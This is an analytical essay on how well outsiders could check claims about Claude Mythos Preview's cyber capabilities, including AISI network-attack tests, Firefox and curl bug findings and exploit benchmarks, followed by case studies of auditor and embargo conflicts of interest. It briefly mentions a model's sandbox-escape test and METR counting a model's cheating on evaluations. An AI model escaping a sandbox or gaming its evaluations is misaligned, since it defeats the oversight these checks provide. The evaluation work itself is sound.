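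The test conditions favored the attacker. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result reveals little about its skill with industrial systems. Anthropic's system card reports another failure, in tests by unnamed outside partners. The model found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code.

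The AI Security Institute (AISI) later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partners had been using the newer version since 7 April. So even though AISI had direct access, its first results understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic was giving partners.

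### What partners found in their own code

Mozilla ran the model on the code for its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos Preview "and other AI models" with helping it find and fix an unprecedented number of security bugs. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of them in Firefox 150, some up to 20 years old. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from a previous record of 76, set in March.

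Mozilla is a credible witness that the flaws existed, as are other software makers that confirm flaws in their own code. But outsiders can't reproduce the count of 271 from Mozilla's security advisory. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the advisory credited Claude on only three CVEs, the public records that identify vulnerabilities. This doesn't contradict the figure of 271, since one CVE can cover many bugs that a company found internally.

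Most of the other partners' results reached the public through Anthropic. In May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but Epoch AI notes that the company's statement also covered OpenAI's models.

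Public records of the vulnerabilities took months to accumulate. A week after the launch, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, and one that mentioned Glasswing. By November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 230. The published ones include flaws in Linux, the nginx web server and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Outsiders can examine these, but the dashboard's totals combine Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models.

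### The projection of 3,900 severe flaws

In April, Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reviewed reports to thousands of severe flaws. On 22 May, Anthropic published a larger set of results, from scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

- Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202.
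- They judged 1,587 to be real, or 90.6%.
- They confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, or 62.4%.

Anthropic applied the last percentage to the whole list:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

The company rounded this to "nearly 3,900" severe flaws. The calculation assumes that the 4,450 unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, and this becomes easier to see if the confirmed flaws are kept apart from the guess:

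total = 1,094 + 4,450 × (share of unchecked flaws that reviewers would confirm)

If reviewers confirmed only 40% of the unchecked flaws, the total would be about 2,870, roughly 1,000 fewer than Anthropic projected. If they confirmed none, it would be 1,094. Anthropic's figure of 3,900 is therefore uncertain, but "thousands" is a fairly safe description because the total would stay above 2,000 if reviewers confirmed at least about one in five of the unchecked flaws.

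The true share could well be lower than 62.4%, because reviewers still get the most serious findings first. If the firms started with flaws that the model had rated critical, most of the remaining ones would be rated high, and a reviewer who rated one of those a single level lower would make it medium. Anthropic could largely settle the question by having someone review a random sample of 200 unchecked flaws, which would give the share to within about seven percentage points.

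The May figures also suggest that the first sample overstated the accuracy of the model's severity ratings. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. By May, they were confirming only 62% of its high and critical ratings, or 69% excluding findings that weren't real. The two measures aren't identical, but such a large fall would be expected if the early sample contained the clearest cases.

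### How maintainers rated the flaws

Unlike the security firms, the maintainers who receive the reports don't work for Anthropic. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the maintainers' severity ratings with the model's about five months after the launch. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, suspects that the model rated severity in a generic way, without instructions from an expert. Maintainers know which parts of their software an attacker can reach, so their ratings deserve weight, but some may want to play down flaws in their own work. Anthropic's list leaves out the detailed scores that would help explain the gap.

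Garrity also questioned the share of findings that Anthropic counted as real, then 91.4%, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings while maintainers had fixed only 202. That comparison is weaker than it looks because a fix can take months. Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if someone else had already reported the bug, or if the bug is real but the maintainer won't fix it. A rate above 90% is therefore better evidence that the bugs exist than that the reports were useful. The other discrepancies Garrity found are harder to explain, including that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its own detailed list showed 202.

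The totals kept growing through the autumn.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The May reporting and patching figures come from that day's version of Anthropic's dashboard, and the November column covers all Claude models. The patched share of reported flaws doubled but stayed low. Patching was slow even for severe flaws. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75, and it had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. The company said that the usual 90-day window hadn't ended, that it had probably overlooked some patches, and that volunteers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

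By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them real, or 94.2%. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the reports maintainers now get, because Anthropic had sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without this review. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that these may contain false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that contractors would validate every report before it went out, but that this might have to change.

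### Finding a flaw in one function

In May, Anthropic accepted that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Two security companies without access to Mythos Preview tested public models on code containing the flaws Anthropic had published.

Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight cheap models tested, most of them free to download, recognized the flaw that Anthropic had showcased in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens. The flaw is a classic one in which a function sets aside 128 bytes of memory, fills 32 of them, and then copies up to 400 bytes of network data into the remaining 96 without checking the length. Up to 304 bytes spill into other memory, and an attacker can use them to take control.

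The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a very large number wrapping around and becoming negative. One model explained the whole flaw, another explained part of it, and a third described the code as robust. Fort also gave the models hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

After a reader objected that a useful tool must also recognize safe code, Fort tested models on the patched FreeBSD function. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, labeled it safe in all three runs. Three others labeled it vulnerable every time, with made-up reasons. If a model labels the function vulnerable whether or not the flaw is present, that label is not evidence of the flaw.

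This is why it is much easier to find a flaw in a supplied function than in a whole codebase. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 10 have a dangerous flaw. One model flags all 10 but also flags 30% of the safe functions. Another flags the same 10 but only 0.1% of the safe functions. If they were given only a flawed function, the two models would look equally good. On the whole project, the first would produce about 3,000 false alarms and the second about 10. An engineer who took an hour to check each false alarm would need well over a year for the first model's and little more than a day for the second's.

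Searching the whole codebase also requires establishing things the function doesn't show, such as whether an attacker can reach it and whether another part of the program has already checked the length. Fort acknowledges that his tests skipped this. He argues that a well-designed system around the model can narrow the search and filter out false alarms, and that such a system matters more than the choice of model. He may be right, but he didn't test this in the experiment, and he is the founder of AISLE, which sells such a system. He did publish the full transcripts, and anyone can repeat the tests cheaply.

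Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test. The company, which sells a product for finding flaws, gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 whole files. Each model divided the file into chunks, and separate agents then searched the chunks and could look at the rest of the code. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth.

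| Flaw | Cheap models shown the function (Fort) | Opus 4.6 given the file (Vidoc Security) | GPT-5.4 given the file (Vidoc Security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD memory overflow | 8 of 8 models | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD wraparound | 1 of 8 fully, 1 partly | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Botan certificate check | Not tested | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg video decoder | Not tested | Partial | Partial |
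| wolfSSL certificate check | Not tested | Partial | Partial |

The OpenBSD result is the most damaging to Anthropic's claim, because Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy, found one of the claim's subtlest examples every time. Vidoc Security knew which file to scan because Anthropic had already identified the flaw, but Anthropic's method also ranked a project's files and told each run to focus on one. Scanning a file cost Vidoc Security less than $30, and Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20 each, so a patient user of Opus 4.6 could probably have afforded the same search. That user would still have had to separate the real flaw from false alarms, and Vidoc Security doesn't report how many of those there were.

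On wolfSSL, an encryption library, the public models flagged a missing check in the right place but were wrong about what it was supposed to prevent. Neither company built a working attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* acknowledges that both studies left open whether Mythos Preview was better at building one, so its headline goes well beyond the evidence.

### One flaw in curl

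The most widely quoted disappointment came from curl, a data transfer program that runs on phones, cars and televisions and has more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that a Linux Foundation project offered him access to Mythos Preview and he signed a contract, but nothing happened for weeks. Someone else who had access then offered to scan curl for him, and he received a report on 6 May.

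The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg and his security team spent several hours reviewing them. They rejected three as false alarms because curl's documentation already described the behavior, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. This left one low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about 20 bugs that weren't security problems, with hardly any mistakes.

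Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Those tools had also found perhaps a dozen or more real vulnerabilities. But he pointed out that they had gone first and had easier bugs to find. He also wrote that curl is one project and the model might be much better on others. People who quoted him as proof that Mythos Preview was ordinary left out this caveat.

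Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so any tool that scanned it after the others would probably have found little. A fairer comparison would run Mythos Preview and the earlier tools on the same version of curl, from before any of them had scanned it. The case is better evidence about false alarms, since curl's maintainers judged only one of the five findings to be a vulnerability. Anthropic's reviewers might have counted some of the rejected findings as real, because they count bugs that a maintainer regards as outside the project's responsibility.

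Stenberg later published the full report, so other people can check his judgments.

### More flaws or more searching

The Firefox results look like the opposite of the curl results, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model itself. In February, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, and two versions later Mythos Preview found 271, about twelve times as many. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* explains that Mozilla had also become much better at running such models at scale, and the February search had lasted only two weeks. To isolate the model's contribution, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 through the improved system on the same code at the same cost.

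Epoch AI found that at 21 notable organizations, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Here too, it was hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the model, because Anthropic's free credits paid for this kind of search and an older model might also have found many more flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities but that its advantage over earlier models was unclear. It thought the model's real strengths might be that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

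The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a test that Anthropic ran itself, using only its own models. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from each run, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the lowest two tiers, about twice as many, plus a handful in tiers 3 and 4 and ten in tier 5, which neither of the other models reached.

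### Turning flaws into attacks

Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at building exploits, which is much harder than causing a crash. In one of Anthropic's most quoted results, the model built 181 working exploits for Firefox, compared with two for Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, Mozilla had already patched them, and the test left out the sandbox and other defenses that protect a real Firefox user. Schneier and Lie described the result differently, as 181 usable attacks on flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

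The test gave the model 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each, or 250 attempts in all. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs. The system card shows the results in charts, and a web page called *Firefox 147* gives them as percentages:

| Mythos Preview's result | All bugs | Without the top two |
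|---|---|---|
| Full control of the program | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Full or partial control | 84.0% | 85.2% |

The figures for all bugs match the counts in Carlini and colleagues' report, where 181 of 250 attempts gave full control (72.4%) and another 29 gave partial control, for a total of 84.0%. So the fall from 72.4% to 4.4% is real, and it means the 181 exploits were mostly repeated attacks on two unusually convenient bugs.

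Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control as often as before. Opus 4.6 did so in only 7.6% of attempts and almost never gained full control. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different bugs to take full control, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably.

Two tests by academic researchers support the same conclusion. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, and scores its attacks automatically. Mythos Preview could run code of its choice in 21 cases. No other model did so in the standard setup, though one did in two cases with its own proprietary tools. The second test, ExploitGym, uses 898 flaws in a wider range of software, with some defenses switched off. Within the two-hour limit,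 Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times.

ExploitBench reports results for Mythos Preview from tests that Anthropic ran. Anthropic sent all the results and transcripts to the outside researchers who had designed the benchmark, and they verified them. This is a useful compromise because outsiders chose the method and could look for cheating, and Anthropic didn't have to hand over the model. However, the researchers had to trust Anthropic to send every run, including the bad ones.

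### GPT-5.5 and the June release

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's first AISI results within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Critics could reasonably ask why Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell when customers could buy a model that did about as well.

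The earlier results compared GPT-5.5 with the older version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview finished it in six. This gap could still be luck. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their scores would differ by three or more over a third of the time. Cooling Tower, which only Mythos Preview had finished, and the exploit-building tests are better evidence of a difference.

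Epoch AI put the models on one scale by combining about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit-building. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some older tests did not show the gap because both models scored near the maximum on them.

The June release did little to settle the argument, because Opus 4.8, a much weaker model, handles Fable 5's security work. On one test of complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI reports success rates of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.

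Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the older trend in April, so the trend would have reached the model's level by about November 2026. This fits Anthropic's forecast that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months.

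## Whether money and dependence change what checkers report

Many of the people who judged Claude Mythos Preview had a financial interest in the result. Anthropic paid the firms that reviewed its findings, some of its partners sell security products, and the two companies that credited public models with much of the same work sell their own tools. These interests don't prove that anyone distorted a result. Researchers can measure how money affects a checker's report only if they know what an honest report would have contained, which is rarely possible in AI. Economists have measured this effect in reports on factory pollution in India.

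### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

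- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

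The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers repeated measurements at some of these factories too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Auditors hired by the factories they checked put 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, while the engineers put 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

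The new system didn't end false reporting. Too many particle readings are still slightly below the limit, a figure auditors can report to help a client without attracting attention.

| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Factory hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for factories that hadn't chosen them, so the new system probably hadn't just attracted more honest people. Gujarat already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing one factory more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for false reports. Yet factories that hired their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for work that would typically have cost about 40,000,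 so many auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

The experiment is strong evidence that a checker who depends on the client for the next job can report falsely on a large scale, and that the same checker can report much more accurately under different terms. But applying the 29% figure to AI would be a mistake.

An AI evaluator who invented results would risk much more than a Gujarat auditor, because other specialists read and criticize METR's reports, while the regulator barely read the Gujarat ones. But AI results are harder to check than pollution readings, which a second team can repeat with the same instrument ten days later. Two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model, and METR alone got very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator could therefore favor a client through such choices without inventing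 anything, and a re-check might not expose it.

The researchers also made their changes all at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. With re-checks alone, for example, an auditor who wants repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. A reform of AI evaluation that copied only the central fund might therefore achieve much less than the full set.

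Credit ratings are a closer match to AI evaluation in one respect, because a rating is a judgment and not a measurement. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused the top grade. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Nobody appears to have compared AI evaluators in this way.

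### Paying to hear first

In software security, disputes about money have mostly concerned who learns of a flaw first. In 2001, CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosure, helped found the Internet Security Alliance, whose paying members would get CERT/CC's early warnings. Federal agencies already got these warnings and gave CERT/CC $3.5 million a year, according to internetnews.com's *Groups*. A press report quoted on the Full Disclosure mailing list said membership cost $2,500 to $70,000 a year and that members generally got warnings 45 days before anyone else. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* pointed out that CERT/CC wouldn't collect the money directly. Levy, the critic of Scott Culp's "information oligarchy", objected that a malicious hacker with a business name, a P.O. box and a website could buy advance notice for $2,500.

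CERT/CC lost a valuable source over the arrangement two years later. NGS Software, a British firm with 11 employees, had found the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited. Its co-founder Mark Litchfield learned from a vendor that government departments already knew about flaws his firm had reported in confidence. *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that he complained that CERT/CC had told paying sponsors about six flaws before patches existed. NGS offered to continue under a mutual confidentiality agreement, but CERT/CC declined (Fisher, 2003, *NGS Software to Cease All Future Work With CERT*), and NGS stopped sending it reports.

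CERT/CC's manager, Jeffrey Carpenter, answered that the policy had been public for more than two years and that operators of critical systems needed time to defend them. He also said that members had to sign a strong nondisclosure form (Computer Crime Research Center, 2003). These are reasonable answers, and Litchfield didn't show that any member had leaked or misused a warning. But Litchfield hadn't agreed to let anyone sell access to his unpaid work, and that objection would apply even if every member had kept the warnings secret.

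The Internet Software Consortium (ISC) had a similar dispute over BIND, the program that ran most of the internet's DNS servers. In January 2001, it announced a forum whose members would pay for early warnings and sign confidentiality agreements, though nonprofits could have the fee waived. In *Security information for dollars?*, de Raadt (2001) called charging for security information a terrible idea. ISC's chairman promised in *Frequently Asked Questions About the BIND-Member Forum* (Vixie, 2001) that the forum wouldn't restrict or delay anything the public already received.

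Users had reason to doubt that promise in November 2002. According to Fisher (2002), in *Availability of Patches Stirs Controversy*, ISC had patches for three serious flaws by 30 October, and forum members received them on 9 and 10 November. A security company described the flaws publicly on 12 November, but ISC didn't post the patches until the following evening. For at least a day, attackers could read about the flaws while most users had no fix.

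ISC said it had given the patches to anyone who asked and seemed unlikely to misuse them. Michael Brennen, who ran a Texas domain registrar, asked for them and heard back about eight hours later, only to learn that ISC had added him to an announcement list. He decided to stop using BIND. Webster (2002) reported in *CNET News* that the episode left some administrators worried that developers couldn't be trusted to put security first. The fee may not have caused the delay, since the security company had thought the patches were already available to everyone. But because ISC was charging for early access, users could easily suspect that it had held back the patches to protect what it sold.

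ISC still sells early notice. Under a policy updated in November 2026, support customers normally hear three to five business days before the public, and operating-system maintainers up to 24 hours before. In 2001, Vixie said that a support contract alone didn't qualify anyone. Now every support subscription includes early notice, and ISC's *Early Vulnerability Notification (EVN)* cites how fast AI finds flaws as a reason to subscribe. The subscriptions help pay for free software that everyone can use, and a few days' notice on published terms is much easier to defend than 45 days.

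### Six more weeks for Xen

Members of an embargo can have money at stake even if they paid nothing to join. Xen is software that lets one computer run many separate virtual machines, and cloud companies depend on it. In April 2012, the project's security team privately told a list of large users and vendors about a serious flaw, with publication set for 1 May. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (2012) contains the team's dated log of what happened next.

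Three days before the deadline, one member of the list asked for more time, and the team refused. The member then asked other companies for support, exaggerated how much support it had, and pressured the employers of some of the security team. Chief executives of several companies became involved. About 13 hours before publication, the member contacted the employer of the person who had discovered the flaw. The discoverer then requested a delay, and the team felt it had to agree because its policy gave the discoverer control of the date. The public learned of the flaw on 12 June, six weeks late.

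The extra time did some good. The discoverer had found that a widely used proprietary operating system also had the flaw, which was a legitimate reason to wait. In May, the team also realized that its original patch was incomplete and replaced it. But the member hadn't known about the bad patch when it started lobbying, and companies that had their fixes ready had to wait to release them.

An employee of a smaller hosting company outside the predisclosure list wrote to xen-devel (2012), the project's mailing list, describing how a competitor had patched and rebooted its machines about a month before disclosure. The employee had no way to find out why at the time. In Xen Project's *Security vulnerabilities*, a member of the security team, writing for himself, blamed "large and powerful corporations" with slow update processes. The project has since changed its rules so that members can't pressure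 a discoverer in this way.

In all three disputes, the flaws were real, and nobody accused CERT/CC, ISC or the Xen team of misdescribing them. Money and influence affected who could act on the information and when. They can distort a test score more than a description of a flaw, because the score depends on choices that readers don't see.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It kept the problems secret so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI released a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

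Few people noticed OpenAI's funding until January 2025, when *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to it. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI replied that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. One reader urged Epoch AI to get that agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

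Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI kept as a check. When the dispute began, the project's leader had said that the holdout set was still in development and that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test. An OpenAI employee said the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

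Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, compared with the 25% from OpenAI's December test that had made the news. There were several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have let the model compute for longer, used better supporting software, or used a different selection of problems. The o3 it eventually sold was also a different model from the one it had tested. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, but customers couldn't get the performance reported in the news.

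Epoch AI now runs its own tests and publishes the results with a notice about the funding. The notice also states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. By April 2026, it also appeared where other organizations republished the data, as in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

The holdout problems make it possible to look for cheating. In the hardest group, Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the private problems and Epoch AI held back the other 20. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. A model that had learned the answers would have done better on the 28. But the 20 may have been easier, which could hide a modest advantage. Dividing the problems at random would have made the comparison more reliable.

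Scores have since risen so far that the original dispute matters less. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model solved 87% of the problems in the first three tiers and 88% in a revised Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 solved about 75%. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September. Privileged access isn't necessary for a high score, and it didn't keep OpenAI ahead. OpenAI was right in 2024 that models were quickly getting better at hard mathematics, even though outsiders couldn't reproduce its score.

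### The best of 27 tries

A developer can get a flattering score without seeing any answers, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test models privately and choose which to release. Meta tested 27 private variants there before launching Llama 4.

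Suppose all 27 are equally good, with a true rating of 1,300, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will be lucky and others unlucky. A developer who publishes only the highest rating has selected the luckiest variant, and on average it will appear to be about 20 points better than it is:

expected overstatement = standard error × average highest value among *n* standard normal draws ≈ 10 × 2.0 = 20

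| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 100 | 25 |

On a chess-style scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the practical error is small, but it can still lift a model past several close competitors. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference. Fresh votes on the chosen variant remove the error, because its earlier luck doesn't affect them.

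Meta also publicized the rating of an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Random error can't explain a gap that large, which arose because the two versions were different models.

Chatbot Arena's operators defended private testing and said that any developer could submit more models. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which sells models that compete on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

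Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 initial partners. If their opinions of it varied and Anthropic published testimonials from only the most impressed, readers would get too favorable a picture even if every partner was honest. To correct for this, readers would need to hear from all the partners or from a few chosen at random.

### Who gains in 2026

Praise from Glasswing partners that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, is weak evidence of the model's capabilities, because fear of AI attacks is good for their business. But Mozilla, which has no such product to sell, was at least as enthusiastic, so the praise can be explained without commercial interest. Commercial interest may still have had an effect, which can't be ruled out by comparing a handful of partners who scanned different code.

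A rough equivalent of the Gujarat re-checks exists for the security firms that Anthropic paid to review its findings. Among flaws they judged to be real, the firms upheld 69% of the model's high and critical ratings. Garrity's later comparison with maintainers' own ratings implies that the maintainers upheld at most 56%. Payment could have made the firms generous, but maintainers could also have played down flaws in their own software, and the two groups rated different sets of flaws. Anthropic could find out more by having a firm it didn't choose review about 350 of the 1,752 reports from May, selected at random.

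METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in funding it announced in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. It doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, so it lacks the simplest reason to please them, though it still needs access and has accepted free use of models. People who fund a search for dangerous capabilities probably believe such capabilities are coming, which might encourage alarming findings more than lenient ones. METR has published conclusions that developers disliked and others that they welcomed, so its record doesn't show an obvious tilt either way.

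It is hard to make a checker's funding independent of the developer. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. The board still depends on Meta to add more money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US government and carmakers, and separate committees choose and review its research. This makes it hard for a sponsor to punish the people who produced a result it dislikes.

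People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Tamay Besiroglu, who answered critics on Epoch AI's behalf during the FrontierMath dispute, left in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI developers. Such moves bring in expertise that evaluators badly need, but they also mean that an evaluator may be judging a future employer or customer. None of these three moves is evidence that anyone changed a finding. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, mainly to protect developers' secrets, but a waiting period would also make a job offer less useful as a reward.

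Skeptics can profit too. The short seller in the CTS Labs affair stood to gain from making AMD's flaws sound ruinous. AISLE's first tests of cheap models left out repaired code, which favored the kind of product AISLE sells. Leaving it out is also an easy mistake to make, and anyone who suspects bias can rerun the tests.

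## Who is let into an embargo and how the secret gets out

Even an honest, well-funded checker can't examine something she hasn't been told about. An embargo deliberately excludes most people, including some who might have noticed a mistake. If the secret gets out early, everyone who was excluded has to catch up in a hurry. Defenders of early-access programs accept these drawbacks because they expect the secret to be kept long enough to protect people. That expectation can be tested against the many embargoes that have failed in software security. One of the largest involved almost every computer in use.

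### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on the work early. In 2017, several research teams found that an attacker could use the traces of this early work to read memory that should have been off limits, including passwords and encryption keys. They called the flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Cloud companies faced the greatest risk because they run different customers' programs on the same machines. Nobody could fully repair the processors already sold, so the makers of processors, operating systems and browsers had to work around the flaws together.

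The researchers, who included Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, told Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The chipmakers then decided who else should know. They assumed that Horn had told Google's own security staff, but he hadn't, and Google's incident response team heard 45 days later, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). Most of the later dates below come from *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (2019), by the Linux developer Thomas Gleixner.

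| Who | When they learned | Notice before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 7 months |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | 5½ months |
| Microsoft and Apple | August | 4 to 5 months |
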